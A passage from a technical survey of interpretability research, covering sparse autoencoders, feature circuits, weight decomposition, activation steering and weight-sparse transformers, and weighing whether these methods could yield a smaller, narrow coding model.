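The reconstruction always leaves something out. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. When they replaced those activations with the reconstruction, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. Even a very large dictionary therefore missed much of the information that later layers use.

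Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, measure how much a missing remainder matters for one ability. They write the activations as x = x̂ + ε(x), where ε(x) is the error of the reconstruction, and treat both the features and the error as parts of the model. The task is to choose the right verb form, for example "has" or "have" after "The secretaries near the cars". They set every part outside a candidate circuit C to its average value and calculate

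faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the model's average preference for the correct verb, M is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every part set to its average value. A circuit that preserves the whole ability scores 1.

About 100 parts were enough to explain most of the ability in Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters, and about 500 were enough in Gemma-2-2B. Explaining half of it with neurons instead of features took around 1,500 neurons in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma. The comparison favors features, because the error at each point counts as one part but contains everything the dictionary failed to capture there. When Marks and colleagues removed the errors in the residual stream, the models did much worse, and adding more features could not compensate. Removing the errors in the attention and feed-forward layers did less damage.

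Circuits small enough for a person to read explained less of a model's behavior. For sentences such as "The girls that the teacher sees have", Marks and colleagues examined a circuit with 86 parts in Pythia and one with 223 in Gemma. Both had a faithfulness of 0.21, so a developer who kept only these parts would have kept about a fifth of the model's ability on the task. The features had understandable roles. Some detected whether the subject was singular or plural, others detected the end of the clause between the subject and the verb, and others promoted the matching verb. Much the same circuit handled phrases like "near the cars", which is more evidence that networks use the same parts for different cases.

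The choice of dictionary also affects which features appear. To describe a quoted string in Python, a dictionary could use one feature for quoted text and another for Python, with a penalty of 2λ, or a single feature for "quoted text in Python", with a penalty of λ. A larger dictionary can hold more of these combined features, so it may split general features into specific ones whether or not the model computes them separately. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, list this lack of a single correct set of units among the method's problems, along with large reconstruction errors. Jørgensen and Hansen also cite a 2026 paper by Paulo and Belrose, which found that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features.

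A count of the features needed for code would therefore depend on the dictionary used. The formulas for the size of a narrow model require a count that depends only on the network, and current dictionaries can't provide one.

### Removing chosen features from a classifier

Marks and colleagues also provide the clearest case of someone choosing features by hand and changing a model's behaviour as intended. They trained classifiers to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so a classifier could get every example right by detecting gender, and comparing its answers with the labels would not reveal the mistake.

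They built one classifier on Pythia-70M and another on Gemma-2-2B by training a simple output layer on each model's activations. They then used gradients to estimate how much each feature affected the classifier's decision, much as Michaud and colleagues did for groups of weights. After looking at the texts that activated each feature in the resulting circuits and the words it promoted, they judged 55 of the 67 features in the Pythia circuit and 43 of the 46 in the Gemma circuit irrelevant to a person's profession. In biographies of women, some of these features promoted words associated with women.

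They set the irrelevant features to zero, and in one version also retrained the output layer on the same biased examples. The test data contained equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, "gender" is how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. "Worst group" is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any of the four groups.

| Version | Pythia: profession | Gender | Worst group | Gemma: profession | Gender | Worst group |
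|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any features were removed | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% | 18.2% |
| Random features removed | 61.8% | 87.5% | 24.4% | 67.3% | 82.3% | 18.0% |
| Chosen features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% | 50.0% |
| Chosen features removed, output layer retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% | 92.9% |
| Neurons most involved in gender removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% | 65.1% | 84.3% | 5.6% |
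| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 50.6% | 93.1% |

The edited classifiers did almost as well as those trained on balanced data, although their own training data contained no female professors or male nurses. Retraining on the biased examples did not bring back the reliance on gender, though it could easily have done so. Removing neurons instead of features worked much worse, even though Marks and colleagues used the balanced data to choose the neurons, because the neurons most involved in gender also helped to recognise the profession.

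This is good evidence that developers can identify parts and remove them cleanly, but only for a choice between two professions. The developer of a coding assistant would have to judge many thousands of features and leave intact everything that code depends on. The classifier also didn't get smaller. Its circuit had 12 relevant features left in Pythia and three in Gemma, but the model still has to run in full up to where each of those features appears. Setting a feature to zero adds computation, because the autoencoder first has to calculate how strong the feature is.

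### Decomposing the weights instead

A dictionary describes activations, whereas a smaller model needs fewer weights. Braun and colleagues therefore decompose the weights directly. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, writes a network's full list of weights θ* as a sum of components:

θ* ≈ P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

Each component has an entry for every weight in the network, so it can describe a mechanism spread over several layers. Braun and colleagues give the example of a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. Many neurons may help store this fact, but a single component could hold all the weight changes that store it. Setting that component to zero should then change the network's output only on inputs for which it uses the fact.

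Training combines three losses:

- **Faithfulness** is the average squared difference between θ* and the sum of the components.
- **Minimality** measures how well a few components can do the whole network's work on each input. The method uses gradients to pick the k components that matter most for that input, builds a network from those alone, and compares its output with the original's.
- **Simplicity** penalises components that use many directions or many layers. It does this through the singular values of each component's weight matrices, which show how strongly the matrix acts along each of its independent directions.

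Braun and colleagues tested the method on three small networks whose mechanisms they knew. In Elhage and colleagues' toy model of superposition, it found one component for each feature. It also separated the functions in a network that computed more functions than it had neurons, and in a version that spread those functions over several layers. In all three networks, the components matched the true mechanisms with small errors. These results are encouraging for separating overlapping parts, but the method needs a lot of compute, is sensitive to its settings and is unproven beyond toy models.

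Later in 2025, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced stochastic parameter decomposition, which is less sensitive to its settings. It learns how much each component matters for each input and randomly weakens the unimportant ones during training, instead of selecting a fixed number of components. They used it to recover the known mechanisms of somewhat larger toy networks.

In principle, a developer could add up only the components the model uses for coding. The result would have as many weights as before, unless the remaining components were simple enough to store in a shorter form. In a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, a component that reads one direction and writes one direction takes only 2,000 numbers to store. Keeping 200 such components would take 400,000 numbers instead of a million, but keeping 500 would take the full million. The size of the coding model therefore depends on how many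 components coding needs in each matrix. The toy experiments tested whether the method finds the right mechanisms, but they could not measure this number because toy networks can't write code.

The method in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) can handle much larger models because its decomposition is less ambitious. It replaces a weight matrix W with the product of two mostly zero matrices, A and B. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. The method chooses A and B to minimise the average of ‖hW − hAB‖² over a sample of real activations h, with a limit on the number of non-zero weights.

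Yan and colleagues first replaced one feed-forward matrix at a time in GPT-2 Small, three Qwen2.5 models with up to three billion parameters, and Qwen3.5-27B. In GPT-2, their method needed only a few thousand word fragments of sample text to make a close replacement, while the methods they compared it with needed about a million. They then ranked the units by their effect on simple tasks, such as choosing a pronoun to match a name. At equal accuracy, the circuits they found had fewer connections than those from the other methods. Exact factorisations with few zeros needed more connections, so the zeros make the circuits small. They also tried a 2026 successor to Bushnaq's method, but in its original form it didn't match the model's predictions closely enough to compare circuits.

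Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in GPT-2 Small at once. The new matrices had 26.77 million non-zero weights, about 68% fewer than the originals. Small errors in each layer accumulated, and the loss was 3.90. They then trained the non-zero weights on 16 million word fragments without adding any connections, which lowered the loss to 3.44. A model of equal size trained with sparse weights from the start reached 3.45 after 2.9 billion word fragments, but the 16 million figure excludes the data originally used to train GPT-2.

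This decomposition comes closer than the others to producing a smaller working model. The saving in memory is less than 68%, because a sparse matrix must also store the positions of its non-zero weights. At two bytes for each weight and two for its position, the matrices would shrink from about 170 megabytes to 107. The compression also depends little on understanding the model, since Yan and colleagues took the factorisation from earlier work on compressing models and looked for meaning in the units afterwards. The smaller GPT-2 is still a general model, because they kept all the units rather than only those that serve one domain.

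A developer could try to narrow it by fitting A and B to activations from Python files instead of general web text, so that the limited number of non-zero weights would go to the directions used for code. Yan and colleagues found some support for this in one GPT-2 matrix. Fitting to sample activations reproduced the original weights less accurately than fitting to the weights themselves, but it preserved the model's predictions better under heavy compression. They also warn that the units still interact and that some respond to more than one thing.

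### How steering works

The simplest form of steering adds a multiple of a feature's direction v to the activations h at some layer:

h′ = h + αv

The direction can be a row of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. It can also be computed without a dictionary, from labelled examples. For instance, the average activation on texts about baseball minus the average on other texts gives a baseball direction.

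Take a layer with three activations, h = (2, 1, 0), and a baseball direction v = (0.6, 0, 0.8), which has length 1. The dot product of h and v is 1.2, so the layer contains a little baseball. Adding the direction with α = 5 gives

h′ = (2, 1, 0) + (3, 0, 4) = (5, 1, 4)

The dot product with v is now 6.2, and later layers respond as if the text were strongly about baseball. But suppose the direction u = (0.8, 0.6, 0) represents formal writing. Its dot product with the activations also rises, from 2.2 to 4.6, because u and v overlap. Features overlap less in a real layer, which has thousands of dimensions, but there are many more of them to disturb, and stronger steering disturbs them more.

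With an autoencoder, a developer can instead set the feature's strength to a chosen value. Raising the strength from 2 to 7, for example, adds 5v to the activations. Setting it to zero suppresses the feature, as in the professions experiment. Jørgensen and Hansen add the reconstruction error back afterwards, which preserves the parts of the activations that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

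### Steering compared with prompting

*AxBench*, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, compares steering a model towards a concept, such as baseball, with fine-tuning it and with asking for the concept in the prompt. It uses 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope. For each concept, the model answers ordinary instructions while one of the methods pushes it towards the concept. Another language model then scores the answer from 0 to 2 on whether it includes the concept, whether it follows the instruction and whether it reads fluently.

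The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three scores, which heavily penalises a low score on any of them. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single zero makes the overall score zero. The penalty matters because strong steering can easily produce text full of references to baseball that no longer answers the request. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, chose the strength that scored best on half the instructions, and tested it on the rest.

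The table shows results for Gemma-2-9B at two of its 42 layers. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small addition to its weights. ReFT-r1, a method by Wu and colleagues, learns a direction from labelled examples and uses it both to detect a concept and to steer towards it. The last two rows come from Arad and colleagues, who, in response to the benchmark, discarded features with little effect on the output.

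| Method | Steering at layer 20 | Steering at layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference of averages | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Sparse autoencoder, Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Sparse autoencoder, Arad and colleagues, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Sparse autoencoder, Arad and colleagues, strictest filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |

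Prompting doesn't depend on a layer, so its two scores are nearly equal. It was clearly the best method, and sparse autoencoders were among the worst. They also did badly at detecting concepts, averaging 0.695 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.942 for the difference of averages and 0.914 for a classifier that only counted words. Wu and colleagues attribute this partly to poor labels. If a feature labelled "baseball" really responds to the word "base", steering with it will fail because of the label, even if the direction is sound.

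The filter by Arad and colleagues raised the scores substantially, but it accounts for only part of the improvement in the table, because their scores were higher than the original ones even without it. Each concept in the benchmark came with its own feature, so discarding a feature also discards its concept. The filtered scores therefore cover only the concepts that are easier to steer, while the prompting scores cover all 500. A developer usually starts with a concept and can't drop it just because the dictionary has no good feature for it.

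Using their labels from Stack Exchange, Jørgensen and Hansen brought steering in Gemma-2-9B close to the benchmark's LoRA score for several forums. Their method also starts with the features that best match a label, then tests them. Prompting improved with the simpler labels too, and stayed ahead of steering. They describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model, more useful in research than in products. They also argue that prompting has an unfair advantage because developers trained these models to follow instructions. That may explain the result, but it doesn't help a developer choose a method.

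Better feature selection may close more of the gap. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the features whose activity best predicts a behaviour does not give the best steering, and suggests also including related features that the dictionary has split off. In some tasks, steering already works better than a written instruction. In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026), this was true for most of the seven types of question towards which a model was steered. For four of the seven, the best match with the intended type was above 0.9 out of 1. The text became less fluent when the steering was too strong.

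Steering may work better for suppressing a habit than for adding a topic. Wu and colleagues cite 2024 work by Karvonen and colleagues, who used autoencoder features to stop models from writing regular expressions (compact patterns for searching text) in code. No other method they tested gave a better trade-off between control and the quality of the rest of the output. For safety, though, suppression is much weaker than removal, because the model keeps the ability and anyone who has the weights can run it without the steering.

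### Steering several features at once

The coding assistant might need to write formally, in German, and refuse dangerous requests. In *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026) tested 126 pairs of a language and a behaviour in nine models with up to 14 billion parameters. The pairs combined nine languages with 14 behaviours, such as formal, humorous or truthful answers. The researchers computed their steering directions from differences between average activations, not with autoencoders.

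Adding two directions at fixed strengths gave an average score of 49.6 out of 100, well below the 72.4 for asking in the prompt. One problem is that a fixed strength pushes just as hard when the text is already in German. Gurgurov and colleagues therefore let the strength depend on the activations:

α = w·h + b

Each layer and direction had its own gate parameters, w and b, which were trained while the model and the directions stayed fixed. Training the gates for one attribute at a time and then combining them gave a score of 64.8. Training both gates together, on examples that showed both attributes, raised the score to 82.5, higher than prompting. Training the second gate while keeping the first one fixed gave 78.3.

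The parts thus worked well together only after training together. Gurgurov and colleagues had trained the separate gates on activations that no other direction had altered, but in combination the gates received activations that other directions had changed. A developer who adds a new behaviour may have to retrain the gates for every combination that includes it. This takes little compute because the gates are small, but the developer still can't choose parts and know in advance what they will do together.

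Steering also lowered accuracy on tests of general knowledge. Without steering, two Llama models answered an average of 70.7% of questions correctly across four standard tests. That average fell to 41.6% when steering used two directions at fixed strengths, and to 63.9% when it used jointly trained gates. Gurgurov and colleagues expect some loss from any method that changes activations to enforce extra requirements.

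*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) tests how well the effects of combining steering features can be predicted. It measures 1,024 combinations of 16 published features for Llama 3.1 8B on 1,400 exam questions. When predictions included a term for each pair of features as well as each feature's own effect, the agreement between the predicted and actual rankings of the combinations rose from 0.59 to 0.78, though the predictions were still far from perfect. Sixteen features form only 120 pairs, but 10,000 form about 50 million, far too many to measure one by one.

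Some combinations of features also have meanings that the sum of their directions misses. *PolySAE* (2026) steered GPT-2 Small with a feature for Canada and another for oil, on a prompt about a controversial pipeline that crosses a border. Adding the two directions from an ordinary autoencoder produced "Trans Mountain", a pipeline within Canada, while an autoencoder that also learns how pairs of features interact produced the intended answer, "Keystone XL". The second autoencoder did better than the ordinary one on 21 of 27 such combined concepts.

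### Models built around named concepts

A developer can build named concepts into a model from the start instead of searching for features after training. In a concept bottleneck, the model first converts its input into a list of scores for named concepts, and its later steps use only those scores. Changing a score should then have a predictable effect. In 2026 the company Guide Labs applied the broader idea of building in named concepts to a whole language model, Steerling-8B, which has eight billion parameters.

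A developer can show that changing a concept changes the model's text, but *AxBench* suggests that this test is too easy. In a more useful test, outside researchers would compare changing a concept with asking the same model for it in a prompt. They would also compare the model's general ability with that of an ordinary model trained on the same data.

Marks and colleagues tested the bottleneck idea on a small scale in their experiment with professors and nurses. They trained a classifier whose only inputs were measures of how closely the model's activations matched each concept on a list. It identified the profession correctly in 83.3% of cases with Pythia and 90.2% with Gemma, compared with 93.1% and 95.0% after removing features and retraining the output layer. The bottleneck removed most of the reliance on gender, so its main drawback was lower accuracy. A short list of concepts probably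 omits some of what helps to recognise a profession, and a list for general language would have to omit much more or become very long.

### What these methods add to a model

Marks and colleagues trained dictionaries for Pythia-70M that have 64d features for a layer with d activations. Reading and writing these features takes 2 × d × 64d = 128d² weights, while an ordinary transformer layer has about 12d². Pythia-70M has six layers of width 512, and they trained three dictionaries for each layer and one for the word embeddings. These 19 dictionaries have about 640 million weights in total, nine times as many as the model. In Gemma-2-9B, a dictionary with 131,000 features for a single layer has about 940 million weights.

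A developer who has chosen a feature for steering can discard most of this. One direction and one gate for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B come to about 260,000 numbers, which is negligible compared with the model's eight billion weights. Steering can also save a little computation, because the prompt doesn't need to include an instruction. But the steered model still loads all its weights and uses them for every word fragment. A coding assistant steered away from recipes would therefore need as much memory as before, including memory for any weights that store recipes.

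## Training with sparse weights so that circuits separate

Steering and decomposition both start from a network whose parts are already mixed. A developer could instead discourage mixing during training, which might produce the "pre-carved" networks that Sharkey and colleagues hoped for.

At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code with nearly all of their weights at zero, as described in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. This method limits how many connections join the parts of a network, whereas a sparse autoencoder limits how many features are active at once. In a comment on *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao explains that if most weights are zero, researchers can be sure that the parts interact sparsely, because no stray connections are left to cause interference.

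### Keeping only the largest weights

Training works as usual, except that after each update the training program keeps only the weights furthest from zero in each weight table and sets the rest to zero. For example, if a table contains 0.9, −0.7, 0.2 and 0.05 and the limit is two non-zero weights, 0.9 and −0.7 stay and the others become zero. The program still calculates updates for the zeroed weights, so one of them can return if an update moves it further from zero than a surviving weight.

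The models start out dense, and the limit on non-zero weights tightens gradually, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero at the end. Gao and colleagues also set the smallest three-quarters of the activations to zero at many points in the network.

Distributed representations use up many of the model's limited connections. A neuron needs 50 connections to read the whole of a feature such as "inside a quoted string" if the model spreads it over 50 dimensions, but only one if the feature has its own dimension. In a layer with 2,048 dimensions, keeping one weight in 100 leaves each neuron with about 20 incoming connections. The developer can also widen the model without adding non-zero weights, which relieves the shortage of dimensions that causes superposition in toy models.

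### Finding the smallest circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of Python. In one task, the model has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string, because the code should continue with `.add` for a set and `+=` for a string.

For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could make the choice. A node is a single neuron, one channel of an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one dimension of the residual stream. An edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes. The search gives every node a switch. A node that is switched on works normally, and one that is switched off stays at its average activation over the training data. The search then minimises

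task loss + c × (number of nodes switched on)

where c is the price of keeping a node. An on-off switch has no slope for training to follow, so the program substitutes the slope of a smooth curve. In most experiments the finished circuit had to reach a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the correct continuation a probability of about 86%.

The circuits in a sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted Python equally well. Gao and colleagues checked that the circuits were sufficient by freezing everything outside them. Freezing only the nodes inside them severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were also necessary.

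Making a model sparser without changing its total size shrank the circuits but made its predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed made the circuits smaller and the predictions better. A wider model has more possible places for its connections. A file that stores only the non-zero weights and their positions would hardly grow as the model widens.

Longer training helped less, because it improved the models' predictions but generally made their circuits larger. This could be an obstacle to building small, capable models, because developers commonly improve small models by training them on more text.

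### Closing a string and counting brackets

The circuit for choosing a closing quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Suppose the code so far is `print('hello` and the model must choose between `')` and `")`. The opening bracket and quotation mark form a single token, `('`. In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron has a positive activation on both `('` and `("`, so it detects an opening quotation mark. Another neuron is positive on `("` and negative on `('`, so its sign shows whether the mark is double or single.

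An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second for the value it copies. At the last token, the head attends to `('` and copies the negative value, which the output weights use to make `')` the more likely prediction. If the string had opened with `("`, the copied value would have been positive and the model would have predicted `")`.

The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. A person could inspect all 41, so Gao and colleagues are optimistic that researchers could understand this circuit even without examples of the task. But the other 32 edges may serve other behaviours, and some of the circuit's nodes respond to more than one thing in ordinary Python. Deleting these parts could therefore damage behaviours other than string closing.

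In the bracket-counting task, the model predicts whether a list should end with `]` or `]]`. One attention channel is active at every opening bracket, and an attention head averages this activity over all tokens so far. A second head applies a threshold, so a high average leads to `]]`.

Averaging is a poor way to count brackets because the result depends on the length of the text. If each opening bracket contributes 1, two brackets in ten tokens average 0.2 and one averages 0.1. Two brackets in 40 tokens average only 0.05, so a long nested list looks flatter than a short flat one. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that the full model would mistake long nested lists for flat ones. An unmatched bracket in a code comment caused the opposite mistake. Dense models of similar ability also made the long-list mistake. Predicting failures on new inputs is better evidence of understanding than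 a good score on the examples used to find the circuit.

However, this circuit is much less separate from the rest of the network. Its six main channels have 283 edges to other components. Another 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, left out of the simple description, add 1,217 more. The researchers reached that description by manually removing components that seemed redundant and rescaling others to compensate. They think this circuit would be hard to trace without task examples. The circuit for remembering a variable's type falls in between, with 100 edges on seven channels. Weight sparsity thus separates the circuits for some skills well, but circuits for harder tasks are more entangled.

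### When pruning creates a circuit

A small circuit can perform a task differently from the full model. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the work with models trained on simple stories. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits than a dense model, though the advantage was weaker for predicting whether a sentence ends with a question mark.

Drori then tried the search on a nonsense task. After a phrase such as "when Leo went home,", the circuit had to produce "is" for a male name and "when" for a female one. The model had no reason to learn this rule, but the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with more than 95% accuracy. The circuit for choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10 nodes. Switching off the right combination of nodes can therefore create a behaviour that the model never had.

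Drori also found that such circuits can fail on new cases, which matters even to a developer who only wants a part that works. The task was to complete sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him". All the sentences used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. When both names had the same gender, the original model still gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81%, but many of the circuits gave it almost none. Repeating the search with different random seeds produced circuits that behaved completely differently on these sentences.

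These results don't directly refute Gao and colleagues' circuits. Drori set the switched-off nodes to zero instead of their averages, which made circuits smaller and, as he acknowledges, perhaps less faithful. When he used averages, the circuit for the simple pronoun task had about 100 nodes. He blames the pruning method and leaves open whether sparse training itself is promising. One researcher suggested in the comments that the search should switch off random or deliberately difficult subsets of the unwanted nodes, so that a circuit couldn't depend on one convenient combination.

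Yan and colleagues used averages and still got mixed results when they looked for circuits for four tasks in a weight-sparse model. They had trained this model for comparison, with no limit on activations. For two of the tasks, freezing the circuit barely reduced performance or even improved it, so the circuit was not necessary. Circuits from their own decomposition of a dense GPT-2 were necessary for all four tasks.

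### Can single weights be understood?

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) start from single weights in the feed-forward layers rather than from a task. They set one weight to zero and find the places in a text where the model's predictions change most. They then use a language model to propose short rules that describe these places, such as "the token is `import` or `from`".

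To test a rule, they remove the weight everywhere except where the rule applies. If L₀ is the intact model's loss, L∅ the loss with the weight removed everywhere, and L_f the loss with the weight kept only where rule f applies, then

recovery = 1 − (L_f − L₀) / (L∅ − L₀)

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.004, and keeping it only where the rule applies brings the loss down to 2.001. The recovery is 1 − 0.001/0.004, or 0.75. Keeping the weight only where the rule does *not* apply should give a recovery near zero. A weight passes if the first recovery is at least 0.75, the second is at most 0.25, and the rule covers no more than half of all tokens.

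The table shows the share of non-zero weights that passed each test. The last column is for the strictest test, which requires a reliably high average over ten samples of new text.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
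| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models provide the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and were trained on the same stories. The gap between them is large, but part of it may arise because a sparse model spreads its computation over fewer weights, so removing one has a clearer effect. Using a different language model to write the rules changed the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points but did not change the ranking of the four models.

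Even in the best model, 85% of the non-zero weights failed the strictest test. Some of these weights may still have a clear role, because the rules can refer only to nearby tokens and can't easily express a condition such as "inside an open string". The rules describe when a weight matters, but not what it computes.

Rules like these would only sometimes help a developer who wants to keep code and drop recipes. A weight that matters on `import` clearly belongs to Python, but one that matters after words ending in "-ed" could serve both code comments and recipes.

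### Why sparse models are expensive

According to Gao and colleagues, a weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Gao calls this "a terrible cost" in his comment. If the dense model cost $10,000 to train, the sparse one would cost between $1 million and $10 million.

Graphics cards work best on dense blocks of numbers. They copy a whole block into fast memory and multiply it in specialised units called Tensor Cores. On NVIDIA's H100, these units perform about 989 trillion half-precision operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. When zeros are scattered through a table of weights, the card can treat the table as dense, so that nearly all its multiplications are by zero, or it can pick out the non-zero weights and use the slower units. Gao and colleagues found the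 second option faster only when fewer than 1% of the weights were non-zero.

Current graphics cards support one kind of sparsity, in which at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, but this at most doubles their speed. A custom chip could do better, but it would need extra wiring to send each weight to the right place, so it could not fit as much computation into the same area as a chip for dense matrices.

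During training, the program also has to calculate an update for every weight, including the zeros, to determine which zeros should become non-zero again, and it keeps running averages of past updates for all the weights. Many neurons also become inactive, which wastes part of the model's width. Gao and colleagues expect better methods to reduce some of these inefficiencies, but they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones. They also found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits understandable.

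This is a serious problem for building efficient models. A sparse model might take up little space on disk, but a developer who wants a cheap coding assistant would get a much better one by training a dense model with the same amount of compute. Converting a trained dense model to a sparse one, as Yan and colleagues did, avoids most of the training compute, but the zeros are still scattered through the weights, so the model still runs slowly.

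### Bridges to a dense model

Because dense models need much less compute to run, Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to understand and control a dense one. They trained a sparse model alongside a finished dense model, with a "bridge" before every attention and feed-forward layer. Each bridge has an encoder, which converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which converts them back.

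The bridges learn to predict each model's activations from the other's. Training also uses hybrids of the two models. One hybrid might run three layers of the dense model, convert the activations, and finish in the sparse model, while another starts in the sparse model and finishes in the dense one. Training pushes every hybrid's output towards that of the original dense model, so each sparse layer has to do roughly the same job as its dense counterpart.

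Gao and colleagues tested the bridges by steering a four-layer dense model. In the first test, they took the sparse model's channel for quotation mark type and calculated how its activation would change if a double-quoted string were single-quoted. The bridge converted that change into a change in the dense model's activations. Adding the converted change made the dense model much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark.

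The second test used a channel that marks when a line of code should end in a colon. Python needs a colon after `while True` but a new line after `return True`. Steering this channel towards its value for `while True` made the dense model more likely to write a colon after `return True`, though the effect was weaker than in the first test.

These results are encouraging for steering because the direction comes from a circuit that people have examined. However, the researchers chose both channels by hand and didn't compare them with simpler ways to find a direction, such as subtracting average activations. The method also requires training a sparse model first, which takes a lot of compute. To reduce this, Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged sparse model only on a narrow but important kind of text, such as examples of deception.

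### Other penalties for separate parts

Researchers had already tried other ways to encourage separable structure. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) measured how well networks divide into groups of neurons with strong connections within each group and weak ones between groups. Trained networks were often more divisible than random ones, and additional training techniques made simple networks more divisible with little loss of accuracy.

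In 2023, Ziming Liu and colleagues introduced brain-inspired modular training, which gives each neuron a position in space and penalises connections according to their strength and length. The penalty favours networks in which neurons that work together sit near each other, so separate modules can become visible in a drawing of the network. Liu and colleagues demonstrated the method mainly on small networks with simple tasks.

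Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) found in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability* that clusters of neurons in ordinary trained models were highly entangled. They added a "clusterability loss" that discourages interaction between clusters, and tested it on image classifiers, small transformers that do modular addition, and language models. In the latest version of the paper, retitled *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, they report that the clustered models had smaller circuits but their clusters were no more specialised in particular tasks.

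A network can have nearly independent parts that don't correspond to anything a user would want to remove. For example, each cluster might handle a share of both the code and the recipes, because the penalty favors weak connections between clusters but doesn't specify which skills should go together.

### A small circuit is not a small model

Gao and colleagues' nine-edge string-closing circuit only chooses between two of the 2,048 tokens in the model's vocabulary, at a point where the string is already about to end. It doesn't determine when to end the string or what to write inside it, so it isn't a small language model in its own right.

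The rest of the network also stays in place during the test, with each node frozen at its average activation. A developer could replace all the frozen nodes with a few constants and run the nine edges on their own. The resulting model would be tiny, but it could do little except choose between the two closing marks.

To write Python, a model needs circuits for a huge number of choices, all working at once. Each test holds the nodes outside the circuit at their average activations, but in a combined model many of those nodes would be active as parts of other circuits. Their changing activations could disrupt a circuit that worked well alone. Steering gates showed the same weakness when Gurgurov and colleagues trained them separately and then combined them.

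An obvious first experiment would be to keep the circuits for all 20 tasks in one network, freeze everything else, and check whether the network can still do each task. The next step would be to add more circuits and measure how well the network predicts ordinary Python. Nobody appears to have published a working model assembled this way.

The closest result is in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026), which extracts subnetworks from small networks trained on several rules at once, including five rules for calculating with binary sequences. In both simple networks and a tiny transformer, the subnetworks were more accurate on their own rules than on the others. They could still partly follow the other rules, to an extent that depended on how much computation the rules shared. The subnetworks work after being extracted, but the experiment didn't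 combine them into a new model.

Shared computation also makes circuits hard to remove. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that in ordinary language models, ablating one task's circuit of larger components damaged a second, unrelated task about as much as ablating the second task's own circuit. Circuits made of single neurons were more specific to their tasks. But the neurons that recurred across a task's examples made up only a small part of the circuit for any one example, so removing them would leave much of the mechanism in place.

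Weight-sparse models may do better, since their circuits are smaller. Gao and colleagues showed that freezing a circuit damages its own task, but a developer also needs to know how this affects the other 19 tasks. The researchers trained their models only on Python, so even a perfect result on all 20 tasks would show only that skills within code can be separated from each other. Separating code from other subjects, such as recipes, would remain untested.

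## Assigning capabilities to removable modules during training

Sparse training encourages small circuits but doesn't let the developer choose which skills share them. A developer who knows beforehand which subjects should be removable can leave texts on those subjects out of training, or confine what the network learns from them to weights that the developer will later delete.

### Leaving the unwanted text out

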